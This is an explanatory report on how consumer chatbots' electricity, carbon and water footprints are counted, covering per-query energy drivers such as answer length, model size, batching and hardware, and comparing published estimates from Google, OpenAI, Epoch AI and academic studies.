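# The environmental footprint of consumer chatbots: how the volume of use drives the total

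## What is counted in a chatbot's environmental footprint?

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers everyday questions in ordinary language; OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. The answers come from a large language model, a huge set of numbers that computers in a data centre use to continue a piece of text. Generating electricity for those computers usually releases carbon dioxide and often uses water. Cooling them can use more water, and building them takes energy, water and mined materials. A chatbot's environmental footprint is the sum of these effects over a period, usually a year.

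One query, meaning a user's message and the model's answer, adds very little to a chatbot's total footprint. But people send an enormous number of queries, and the total is the footprint per query multiplied by that number, so any error in the per-query estimate is multiplied too. Published energy figures for similar tasks have differed about tenfold. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, a study of the Gemini app, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) attribute this to disagreement about what to include.

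### From the phone to the data centre and back

When someone types a question into a phone, the phone uses battery charge, and the home router, phone masts and long-distance cables use electricity to carry the message. At the data centre, software assigns the message to a machine. Smaller models may process it first, for example to route it to one of several large models.

The main computation runs on AI chips called accelerators, which are either graphics processing units (GPUs) or chips that companies such as Google design for the purpose. The chips first process the whole message and then produce the answer one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens.

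The server also contains an ordinary processor and memory, which keep the accelerators supplied with work. The company keeps other servers switched on but idle, drawing power, so that the chatbot still responds quickly when traffic jumps or a machine fails. All this equipment turns its electricity into heat. Fans, pumps and often chillers use more electricity to carry the heat out of the building, and some electricity is lost as the building converts and distributes power. The finished answer then travels back over the same networks to the phone.

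This report measures energy in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or a 10-watt bulb uses in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. A billion watt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for whole countries' electricity use.

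Engineers measure cooling and other building overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh of overhead. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives the company's average PUE as 1.09 and the industry's as 1.56. The gap is plausible, since the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* reports that cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in efficient large data centres and over 30% in less efficient company-run ones. But PUE measures only the building's overhead. It counts the electricity used by idle servers as computing, so a data centre full of them can still have an excellent PUE.

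A meter can't measure the energy of a single query, because the same chips process many users' queries at once. For each model behind the Gemini app, Elsworth and colleagues instead added up the electricity used by every machine assigned to it over a day or longer, including idle time and overhead, and divided the total by the number of queries.

### Where the count stops

The measurement boundary of an estimate is the list of what it includes. Elsworth and colleagues count the accelerators, the rest of the server, the idle machines and the building overhead. They leave out the user's phone and the outside network because Google does not control them. That rule is sensible for a company looking for things to improve, but less suitable for a reader who wants to know the whole effect of a query.

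They also leave out training, in which computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's weights until it predicts the text well. Running the finished model to answer queries is called inference. Each query adds to the energy used for inference, but the energy used for a training run stays the same no matter how many people use the model.

Whether a query's footprint should include training depends on the question. Training can be ignored when estimating what one more query adds, but not when dividing the whole footprint among users. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, therefore counts a share of the energy used to develop the model in the energy of a query. That share is hard to estimate, partly because companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release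 as on the final training run, according to Ostrovsky. The total number of queries a model will answer is also unknown until the company retires it.

A chatbot's footprint also includes embodied impact, which is the emissions, water and materials that go into making chips, servers and buildings. A full life-cycle assessment covers mining, manufacture, use and disposal, but few studies include all of these stages. In *The environmental impact of ICT*, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) say that studies usually focus on greenhouse gases and on the production and use stages because data are lacking. Elsworth and colleagues include the emissions from making the accelerators, processors and memory, and spread them over the work that the machines do. Chip factories also use a lot of water, which most estimates for chatbots omit.

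### Carbon: one kilowatt-hour, two figures

The carbon behind a kilowatt-hour depends on which power plants supply it. Accountants state it in grams of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Most large companies have to work it out twice. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance*, the 2015 rulebook for emissions from purchased electricity, requires two totals wherever power contracts carry information about their source. (The GHG Protocol is a partnership of businesses, governments and non-governmental organisations.)

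Location-based emissions are calculated from the average power mix of the local grid, and market-based emissions from the company's electricity contracts. Under the market-based method, a company that contracts for a wind farm's output, or buys certificates that each represent a unit of clean generation, may count that much of its consumption at that source's emission rate.

According to Google's own figures for 2024, reported by Elsworth and colleagues, the grids that fed its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Google subtracted 251 grams for its purchases of carbon-free power, which left 94. A computing job that used one kilowatt-hour therefore counts as 345 grams under the location-based method and 94 under the market-based method, although it used the same electricity from the same grid. The published carbon figure for a Gemini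 query uses the market-based method.

Critics object that a company can buy certificates while its computers run on whatever power the local grid supplies at that hour. Under the present rules, the match need only be "as close as possible" in time. In practice companies match over a year, so solar power generated at noon in July can offset electricity used on a December night. A proposed revision would make large organisations match hour by hour. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), it drew little support, least of all from companies and industry groups. Many respondents said the market-based method is meant to reflect what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to what the company uses. Others feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters thought hourly matching would direct money towards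 new clean plants. The debate will continue for some time, as GHG Protocol (2026) plans to publish a new joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization in late 2028.

The location-based figure is the safer starting point for estimating emissions from a chatbot's electricity, because it does not depend on whether a certificate led anyone to build a new plant. It is still a grid average, and the plants that raise their output when a data centre adds demand may be dirtier or cleaner than that average.

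### Water on site and water at the power plant

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, recommends tracing the heat as it leaves a data centre. Air or liquid picks up the heat at the chips and passes it to a second loop of fluid, which carries it towards the outside of the building. Many data centres then use a cooling tower, where warm water falls through a stream of air and part of it evaporates, carrying the heat away. Others use dry coolers, which blow outside air over a sealed coil without evaporating water. When a company says its servers have "closed-loop liquid cooling", it is describing only how heat leaves the servers. The same building may have a cooling tower on the roof, so the description isn't enough to tell how much water the site uses.

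Water withdrawal and water consumption are often confused. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or another source. Consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. Google consumes about 80% of the water it withdraws, according to Elsworth and colleagues, who prefer to measure consumption because evaporated water is no longer available to others nearby. Withdrawal still matters in a dry month, when even water that will be returned is temporarily missing from the river. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis funded by Amazon's cloud business and published on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, found that some operators report withdrawal, some report consumption, and some don't say which they report.

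Power plants use water as well. Coal, nuclear and many gas plants drive their turbines with steam and need water to cool it. Some pass river water through once and return it warmer, so they withdraw a great deal but consume much less. Wind and solar plants use almost none, while hydroelectric reservoirs lose widely varying amounts to evaporation (*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Clean power therefore does not always save water, and *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about land.

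A simple formula joins the two places. Engineers give on-site water as water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Then:

**water per kWh of computing = WUE + PUE × (litres per kWh at the power plants)**

Dry cooling cuts the first term but usually raises PUE, because fans and chillers have to remove heat that evaporation would have removed. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, modelled this trade-off for data centres in Michigan. Air cooling nearly halved total water consumption compared with evaporative cooling, but it raised water consumption at power plants by about a third, some of it in river basins away from the data centre. The balance would differ on other grids.

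*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes experiments in a data centre with no evaporative cooling, where all the water the researchers counted was consumed at power plants. Elsworth and colleagues count only water consumed at the data centre, so their method would have given a figure of zero for the same work. Masanet applied the designs of earlier studies, which differ in choices like this, to a case study of the United States and got answers that differed about 24-fold.

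### What the electricity bill leaves out

An external cost is harm to people other than the buyer and seller that isn't included in the price. For example, a factory pays for its coal, but if its smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, the price of its goods doesn't include their extra laundry.

In a similar case involving a chatbot, xAI, which makes Grok, installed gas turbines to power a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers which found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Any extra illness falls on the residents and isn't included in what xAI paid for turbines and fuel.

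A data centre's electricity bill covers fuel, the power plants and their staff, and the wires that deliver the power. The chatbot company pays this bill and recovers the money from subscriptions, advertising or investors, while the user pays to charge the phone. Free use is therefore not in itself an external cost, because the parties to the deal pay for the electricity. The bill mostly omits the damage from a warmer climate, the ill health caused by power-plant exhaust, and the loss to other water users when a river or aquifer runs low.

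Some costs are included in the price only in part or only in some cases. In the European Union, power plants must buy permits for their carbon dioxide and pass the expense on, so the price of electricity there already includes part of the climate damage. Either the data centre or all the customers of the local utility can end up paying for new power lines and substations, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes that split as a decision for policymakers.

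### The five factors

The yearly footprint from answering queries is a product of five numbers:

**yearly footprint = users × queries per user × tokens per query × energy per token × carbon (or water) per unit of energy**

This formula is true by definition, because its units cancel to leave only grams of carbon or litres of water. Climate researchers split national emissions in the same way, into population, income per person, energy per unit of income and carbon per unit of energy. The formula is useful because different people determine each factor.

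| Factor | Meaning | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use the chatbot during the year | Users, and the product designers who build it into phones and search pages |
| Queries per user | Average number of queries that each of them sends in the year | Users, and designers through features that prompt further questions |
| Tokens per query | Average amount of text that the model processes and writes, including reasoning that the user never sees | Designers, who set default answer length and reasoning; users, through what they ask |
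| Energy per token | Electricity for one token, with servers, idle machines and cooling included | Engineers of models, chips and data centres |
| Carbon or water per unit of energy | Emissions or water for each kilowatt-hour | Power buyers, who choose sites and contracts; for water, also the engineers who choose the cooling |

The averages have to be means, such as total tokens divided by total queries. Google instead reports the energy of a median Gemini query, because a small number of very heavy queries would raise the mean. The median describes a typical query fairly well, but multiplying it by the number of queries leaves out much of the energy that the heavy ones use. Training and embodied impacts do not rise with each token, so an analyst has to account for them separately, either by adding them at the end or by spreading them over the year's queries.

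The factors also affect one another, so a fall in one is certain to reduce the total only if the other four do not rise. If engineers halve the energy per token and designers respond by letting the model reason for twice as many tokens, electricity use stays the same. The IEA similarly describes AI's energy demand as the result of better efficiency, rising uptake and new capabilities that allow far more energy-intensive uses.

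## What makes one answer use more or less electricity?

Two of the five factors, tokens per query and energy per token, determine how much electricity an answer uses. The energy per token depends on the size of the model, the chips it runs on, and how many other people's queries share those chips at that moment. Researchers usually give it in joules because it is so small. One joule is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

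### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model's weights, also called parameters, are stored in the memory of the AI chips. To process one token, the chips fetch the parameters and do about two arithmetic operations with each, a multiplication and an addition.

The chips process the whole prompt in a single pass, which engineers call prefill. For a 500-token prompt, they can fetch each parameter from memory once and apply it to all 500 tokens, because the whole prompt is available from the start.

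Writing the answer, or decoding, is less efficient because the model produces tokens one at a time and must read its parameters again for each one. A 400-token answer therefore requires reading them 400 times. If the model has 70 billion one-byte parameters, the chips move 70 gigabytes of data for every token, and when serving a single user they do only two operations with each byte. Most of their arithmetic circuits sit idle while the data arrive, but the chips still draw power. In its 2025 analysis of ChatGPT, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach only about 10% of their maximum arithmetic speed when answering queries, compared with 30–50% in training.

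In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe the energy of a query as a fixed part, for setting up and reading the prompt, plus a constant amount for each token of the answer. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, 16 prompts at once, each about 4,000 tokens long, the length of a magazine article. Each query used about 74 joules of chip energy with a 10-token answer and about 371 joules with a 512-token answer, or roughly 0.6 joules for each extra token. At that rate, writing the answer used more energy than the fixed part after about 115 tokens, or some 90 words. Most typed questions are far shorter than these prompts, so writing the answer takes an even larger share of the energy.

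Energy per token can be misleading. In the same figures, the longer answers used five times as much electricity per query, but the energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules because the fixed part of the electricity use was spread over more tokens.

When the prompt is short, the fixed part of the energy use is small, so the total rises roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran small models on the same 15 prompts, using a single consumer graphics card. One model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, used an average of 319 joules per prompt with its optional reasoning mode off and 2,244 with it on. The energy per token hardly changed (0.62 and 0.64 joules), so nearly all of the sevenfold rise came from the extra text.

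For very long answers, energy use rises faster than length. The chips store intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, and they also have to read this growing cache to generate each new token.

When a prompt includes a long document, processing it can use more electricity than generating the answer. Epoch AI estimated that a query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, would use about 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token prompt and almost 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens. Later questions about the same document use less electricity because the chips can reuse stored results.

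### Model size and active parameters

A larger model does more arithmetic and moves more data for each token. In tests by Zähl and colleagues, the version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters used 0.27 joules per token. The version with 7 billion parameters, 14 times as many, used 2.48 joules per token, about nine times as much energy.

Many recent models save electricity by using only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, much of the network consists of blocks called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active.

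The amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters are active for each token, so that number is usually a better guide to energy use than the total number of parameters. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen 3 models of nearly the same total size. The dense model, with all 32 billion parameters active, used 3.56 times as much energy per token as the mixture-of-experts model, with 3 billion of its 30 billion active.

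That is a large saving, but well short of the tenfold gap in active parameters. Total size still affects energy use because the chips have to hold every expert in memory in case the next token needs it. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter one because it had to run on more chips. Mixture-of-experts models are also inefficient when few people are using them. Vellaisamy and colleagues attribute this to the energy needed to send tokens to the right experts, which is shared among only a few answers.

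Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models whose weights anyone can download on seven sets of test questions. The number of tokens a model wrote predicted its energy use much better than its number of active parameters did, partly because many of the models ran with reasoning switched on and wrote far longer answers than the rest. Even so, ranking the models by token count put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Gemma 3 12B and the smaller Gemma 4 E2B wrote almost the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed 23-fold.

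### Sharing the chips

Companies reduce the electricity needed to write each answer mainly by batching, which means processing many users' queries on the same chips at once. When a server works on 100 answers together, the chips can fetch a parameter once and use it for the next token of all 100. The server draws more power than it would for one answer, but its output grows much faster than its power use.

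Chung and colleagues found that processing queries together in larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. The gains shrink as the batch grows. When Qwen 3 32B answered ordinary chat messages, going from 128 simultaneous queries to 512 lowered the energy per token by 28%, from 0.209 to 0.151 joules.

Other tests have found a much lower limit. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that the savings levelled off at about four simultaneous queries. Those batches included padding, filler that brings shorter prompts up to the length of the longest. Chung and colleagues used the kind of software that commercial services run, which adds a new query as soon as another finishes, so their result is the better guide to a large chatbot.

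A company can't enlarge its batches indefinitely, because each query needs memory for its stored results and each user's text appears more slowly as the batch grows. Batching also saves less energy when the model is reading prompts, because a long prompt keeps the chips busy by itself. For ten-token answers, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that processing 16 queries together instead of one cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17-fold with 4,000-token prompts.

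A half-empty server uses more electricity per answer for the same reason. Each time its chips fetch the parameters, they serve fewer answers, and they draw considerable power even when they do little work. Yang and Armour observed something similar when long answers filled the chips' memory. The number of answers in progress fell to 19–37% of its initial level, while power stayed at 78–94% of its initial level. Energy per token rose two- to fivefold, although part of the increase came from the longer text the chips had to reread at each step. A query in the middle of the night can therefore use more electricity than the same query at noon, unless the company moves the night traffic onto fewer machines and finds other work for the rest.

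### Number precision and newer chips

Engineers can also store each parameter less precisely. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the data the chips have to fetch. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models that differed only in this respect, and the 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, with almost no change in test scores.

Their servers were full, but Chung and colleagues found that with only 8 to 16 queries at a time, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and on a lightly loaded server the faster arithmetic doesn't make up for it.

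Newer chips usually reduce electricity use too. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at the same limit on waiting time, and the B200 used less energy per token in 88% of the comparisons. The median reduction was 35%, but in one case the B200 used 53% more.

### One equation for an answer

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, bring these influences together in an equation. All of them work at Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* published the study in 2026. Leaving out a term for future efficiency gains, the equation is:

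**energy per answer (Wh) = PUE ÷ 3.6 × (server power in kW × output tokens ÷ tokens per second)**

"Tokens per second" is the server's speed for all users combined, so it is far higher than the speed at which one person sees text appear. Dividing an answer's length in tokens by this speed gives the seconds of server time it uses. Multiplying by the server's power in kilowatts gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts that to watt-hours. Multiplying by PUE adds the building's cooling and other overhead.

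Model size, batching, number precision and chip type affect an answer's electricity use only through the server's speed and power. The prompt also acts through these, because a server generates fewer tokens per second when it has more input to process. In the benchmark data that Oviedo and colleagues used, a server running Llama 3.1 405B generated about 3,660 tokens per second with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, but only about 580 with 5,000-token prompts and 500-token answers.

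In this illustrative example, a server draws 7.14 kW and generates 2,200 tokens per second, the answer is 300 tokens long, and the building's PUE is 1.15. The answer takes 300 ÷ 2,200 = 0.136 seconds of server time. At 7.14 kW, that uses 0.97 kilojoules, or 0.27 Wh, and the building's overhead brings the total to 0.31 Wh. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others fixed.

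| Input changed | From | To | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.31 Wh |
| Length of the answer | 300 tokens | 600 tokens | 0.62 Wh |
| Speed, with a smaller model | 2,200 tokens per second | 11,000 tokens per second | 0.06 Wh |
| Speed, with half as much work arriving | 2,200 tokens per second | 1,100 tokens per second | 0.62 Wh |
| Server power | 7.14 kW | 9.18 kW | 0.40 Wh |
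| PUE | 1.15 | 1.56 | 0.42 Wh |

Realistic values vary much more for length and speed than for power and PUE. Even moving to a building with the industry's average PUE of 1.56 raises the energy by only about a third, while using a smaller model can cut it to a fifth.

The row for a half-empty server overstates the electricity used per answer, because a server with less work also draws less power. If the server draws 2.7 kW when idle, a figure Oviedo and colleagues use elsewhere in the study, and the rest of its power falls in proportion to its workload, it draws 4.92 kW at half speed. The answer then uses 0.43 Wh, 38% more than on the busy server. Yang and Armour's measurements suggest that power may fall by less than this, so the true figure is probably between 0.43 and 0.62 Wh.

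### Estimates and measurements for open models

Oviedo and colleagues simulated electricity use rather than metering servers. They took published speeds for five open models on fully loaded servers and simulated 10,000 queries per model. For each query, they drew the answer length, server power and PUE at random from ranges they considered realistic. The servers had eight H100 chips and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW, except the one for DeepSeek-R1, which had ten chips and a maximum of 12.5 kW. Typical power was about 70% of the maximum. Every prompt was 500 tokens long, and the median answer to an ordinary query was 300 tokens.

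The closest measurements come from ML.ENERGY, a project led from the University of Michigan that runs open models on its own chips and records the electricity they use. Version 3.0 of its public leaderboard came out in February 2026, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026). The table shows medians for ordinary queries. Oviedo and colleagues chose the measured figures for comparison, and these come from answers that averaged 361 to 389 tokens.

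| Model | Estimate by Oviedo and colleagues | ML.ENERGY measurement (chips only) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 Wh | 0.11 Wh (version 2.0) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 Wh | 0.04 Wh (version 3.0) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 Wh | 0.21 Wh (version 3.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 Wh | no comparable figure |

The estimates and measurements differ by about a factor of two. For the Llama models, most of the gap arises because ML.ENERGY measures only the chips' energy, while the estimates also include the rest of the server and the building's overhead. Yang and Armour point out that in Google's data centres, the total is about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips. Multiplying the measurements by 1.7 gives 0.07 Wh for Llama 70B and 0.36 Wh for Llama 405B, close to the estimates, although Google's ratio also includes idle machines.

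Mixtral doesn't fit this explanation, since its measurement is higher than the estimate even though the measurement counts less. That measurement is also the least certain of the three, because ML.ENERGY measured 0.18 Wh with 16-bit numbers, and Oviedo and colleagues divided that by 1.7 to approximate the electricity used with 8-bit numbers.

The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 also looks odd. It is over 60% higher than the estimate for Llama 405B, a dense model, even though DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters and does less than a tenth of the arithmetic per token. The difference comes from the speed data. The study has only three published speeds for DeepSeek-R1, and the highest is 1,300 tokens per second. For Llama 405B, it has two speeds at the same prompt and answer lengths and with the same number and type of chips, about 2,050 tokens per second from one source and 3,660 from another.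 A speed gap that large changes the energy estimate by almost as much. The result for DeepSeek-R1 may therefore reflect how well engineers had tuned the software at the time as much as the model itself.

More recent measurements are lower. Chung and colleagues, who produced the data behind version 3.0, measured an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) per chat answer across all their models on B200 chips, with answers averaging 717 tokens. Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules (0.03 Wh). Both figures cover only the chips and come from the settings that used the least energy for each model, and the average includes small models. A company that wants faster replies would choose smaller batches and use more energy per answer.

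None of these measurements are of ChatGPT or Gemini. Researchers use open models because they can run them and know their size, whereas the companies behind the biggest chatbots mostly keep their models' size, chips and batch settings secret. Outsiders can time the replies, but that reveals little. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, timed two models on the French company Mistral's online service and on six types of chip that they ran themselves. On Mistral's service, one model took about as long per token as it did on the newer chips and the other took longer, but the researchers could not confirm what hardware Mistral used. Time is also a weak proxy for energy use, because a larger batch makes each answer take longer but use less electricity.

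The assumption of busy servers also lowers the estimates. Oviedo and colleagues multiply their estimate for a whole service by 1.31 to cover quiet hours, spare machines and the network between servers, but they leave this factor out of their figures for single queries. Including it would raise their combined median for models with over 200 billion parameters from 0.31 to about 0.41 Wh. Long prompts would raise it further. When they tested 5,000-token prompts, reading the prompt used most of the energy in queries with short answers.

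Microsoft sells AI services and runs the data centres behind them, so it benefits from the study's conclusion that well-known public estimates are several times too high. That is a reason to check the study's inputs, which anyone can do because it uses published speeds and open models. The Michigan measurements are better support than the authors' assurances, and for the two Llama models they agree fairly well with the study's estimates once the electricity used by the rest of the server and the building is included.

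## How much electricity does a typical answer use, and why do the figures differ?

In 2025, a short text question to ChatGPT or Gemini probably used between 0.2 and 0.4 Wh, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in two minutes. But published figures range from 0.24 to 2.9 Wh, and the highest is still among the best known.

The 2.9 Wh figure comes from Alex de Vries, a researcher who estimated ChatGPT's electricity use in 2023. Other researchers and the media rounded it to 3 Wh and often added that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Google published the figure for a search in 2009, and Oviedo and colleagues think it is probably too high for searches today.

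OpenAI and Google have since given figures for their own chatbots. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that "the average query" uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later that year Elsworth and colleagues put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh. Mistral published emissions instead of energy, and Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that the three companies' numbers are hard to compare because their boundaries, workloads and units differ. OpenAI and Google seem to have published nothing newer. In November 2026 Garland and Heneghan (2026) still used the OpenAI and Google figures in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, although both figures describe the services of mid-2025.

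Outsiders have produced most of the other estimates. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates energy use from how fast models reply. AI Energy Score, a rating scheme, measures the electricity that the chips use when a model runs a standard task. Its ratings appear on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Source | Date | Method | What it counts | Energy per query |
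|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | 2023 | Calculation for ChatGPT from assumed servers and answer length | Servers | 2.9 Wh |
| AI Energy Score | 2025 | Measurement of Llama 3.1 70B, one query at a time | Chips only | 1.72 Wh (mean) |
| Epoch AI | February 2025 | Calculation for GPT-4o | Servers and building overhead | 0.3 Wh |
| Altman | June 2025 | Not given | Not given | 0.34 Wh ("average") |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 2025 | Metering of the machines behind Gemini | Servers, idle machines and building overhead | 0.24 Wh (median) |
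| Jegham and colleagues | 2025 | Inference from the response speed of GPT-4o | Servers and building overhead | 0.42 Wh (mean, short query) |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 2026 | Simulation of three large open models | Servers and building overhead | 0.31 Wh (median; middle half 0.16–0.60) |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | Estimate for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | Answering, plus a share of developing the model | about 0.6 Wh |
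| Garland and Heneghan | November 2026 | Simulation of models of the largest current size | Servers, building overhead, spare capacity and networking | 0.30 Wh (median), 0.80 Wh (mean) |

### Two calculations, ten times apart

Epoch AI based its figure on public information and a few assumptions. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, more than its own best guess. At two operations per parameter, one token takes 200 billion operations, and a 500-token answer takes 100 trillion. An H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, so the answer would need about a tenth of a second of one chip's time at full speed, or about one second at 10% of full speed.

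With its share of the server and the building, each H100 can draw up to about 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed that it draws 70% of that in practice:

**1,500 watts × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh**

Epoch AI checked its rough 10% figure against market prices. If rented H100s ran at full speed, generating a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents. Companies that host the model charged $3.50 on average, about 16 times as much. Their profit margins are probably thin because anyone can offer the same model, so most of the gap must come from chips running far below full speed. Even so, different assumptions about size, speed and length could lower the estimate to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to as much as 4 Wh.

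De Vries used an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed that a query had 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) of output. Typical answers are far shorter, averaging under 270 tokens in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. De Vries also assumed an older chip, the A100, running at full power, and a model with 175 billion parameters.

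According to Epoch AI, the tenfold gap between the 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh estimates is mainly due to the assumed length of the answer. Assuming 500 tokens instead of 2,000 lowers the estimate by a factor of four, if energy rises in proportion to length. That leaves a factor of about 2.4 for the shorter prompt, the smaller model, the newer chip and the lower power draw combined. Most of the drop therefore comes from correcting an assumption, and a smaller part comes from better technology.

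### What Google measured

Each server in the study by Elsworth and colleagues has a host tray, which holds the processor and memory, and one or more trays of AI chips. The researchers measured each tray's power at its power supply. Google's records also showed which model each machine was serving and how long the machine sat idle. The energy total includes the models that write the answers and the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts.

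From each model's total they separated out the building's overhead and the electricity used by idle machines, and divided the rest between the AI chips and the hosts in proportion to their power. For the median text prompt in May 2025, that gave:

| Part | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
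| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 100% (the shares add to 101 because of rounding) |

They also calculated the figure the way most earlier benchmarks had, counting only the AI chips in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh. The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Including all the data centres raises the chips' energy use from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, and adding the hosts, idle machines and overhead brings the total to 0.24 Wh.

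Google's "median" is unusual because it is based on each model's average energy per prompt, not on the energy of individual prompts. Google ranked the models from lowest to highest average, then counted prompts along that ranking until it reached the middle one. The published 0.24 Wh is the average for the model that answered that prompt.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a light model answers 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each and a heavy model answers the other 40% at 2 Wh each. The mean is 0.94 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.24 Wh, and it would still be 0.24 Wh if the heavy model used 20 Wh per prompt.

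Google chose the median to keep a few heavy prompts from dominating the figure. Those prompts are either very long or go to models with few users, and they change a lot over time, so the mean would too. The median is therefore a good choice for describing an ordinary prompt or tracking it from month to month. But the study doesn't publish the mean, or the number of prompts, prompt lengths and mix of models that others would need to calculate it.

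Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports the objection that Google's water figure leaves out the water used by power plants. The electricity figure's largest omission is probably training. It also doesn't cover prompts that ask for images or video.

There is a reasonable case for Google's boundary. The company can meter its own machines, but it would have to guess how much electricity a user's phone and router use, which would make the whole figure less reliable. The boundary is also wider than in most earlier measurements, which counted only the chips or, at most, the chips and the host. Google's additions raised the figure for its own product by about 70%. The boundary leaves out little that matters for estimating the electricity needed to answer one more ordinary prompt, but the lack of a mean is a bigger problem.

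### Working back from response speed

Jegham and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's machines, so they relied on timings from Artificial Analysis, a website that sends test prompts to commercial models and records how long the first token takes to arrive and how many tokens per second follow. For a short query, with a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer, those two numbers give the total response time. Jegham and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of the two numbers for each model to allow for variation between replies.

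The estimate of 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o answer multiplies the time the answer takes by one query's share of the server's power. It assumes that GPT-4o ran on a server with eight H100-generation chips and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. It also assumes that the chips drew 45–60% of their maximum power, that the rest of the server drew 50%, and that the server worked on eight queries at a time. Each query's share is then about 0.65 kW, or 0.73 kW with the building's overhead. At that rate, an answer that uses 0.42 Wh takes about two seconds.

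This method works for any model that outsiders can query, even if the company discloses nothing. Jegham and colleagues covered 30 models and built a public dashboard that updates daily.

The weak point in the estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query is the assumption that eight queries are processed at a time. The study's stated reason is that most models start to reply within a second, which in earlier studies went with batches of 4 to 16. In the study's own test, going from 4 queries to 8 cuts the energy per query by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by another 43%. At those rates, the short GPT-4o query would use roughly 0.77 Wh in a batch of four and 0.24 Wh in a batch of sixteen. Chung and colleagues ran an open model with 128 to 512 chat messages at once. If OpenAI does anything similar, 0.42 Wh is much too high.

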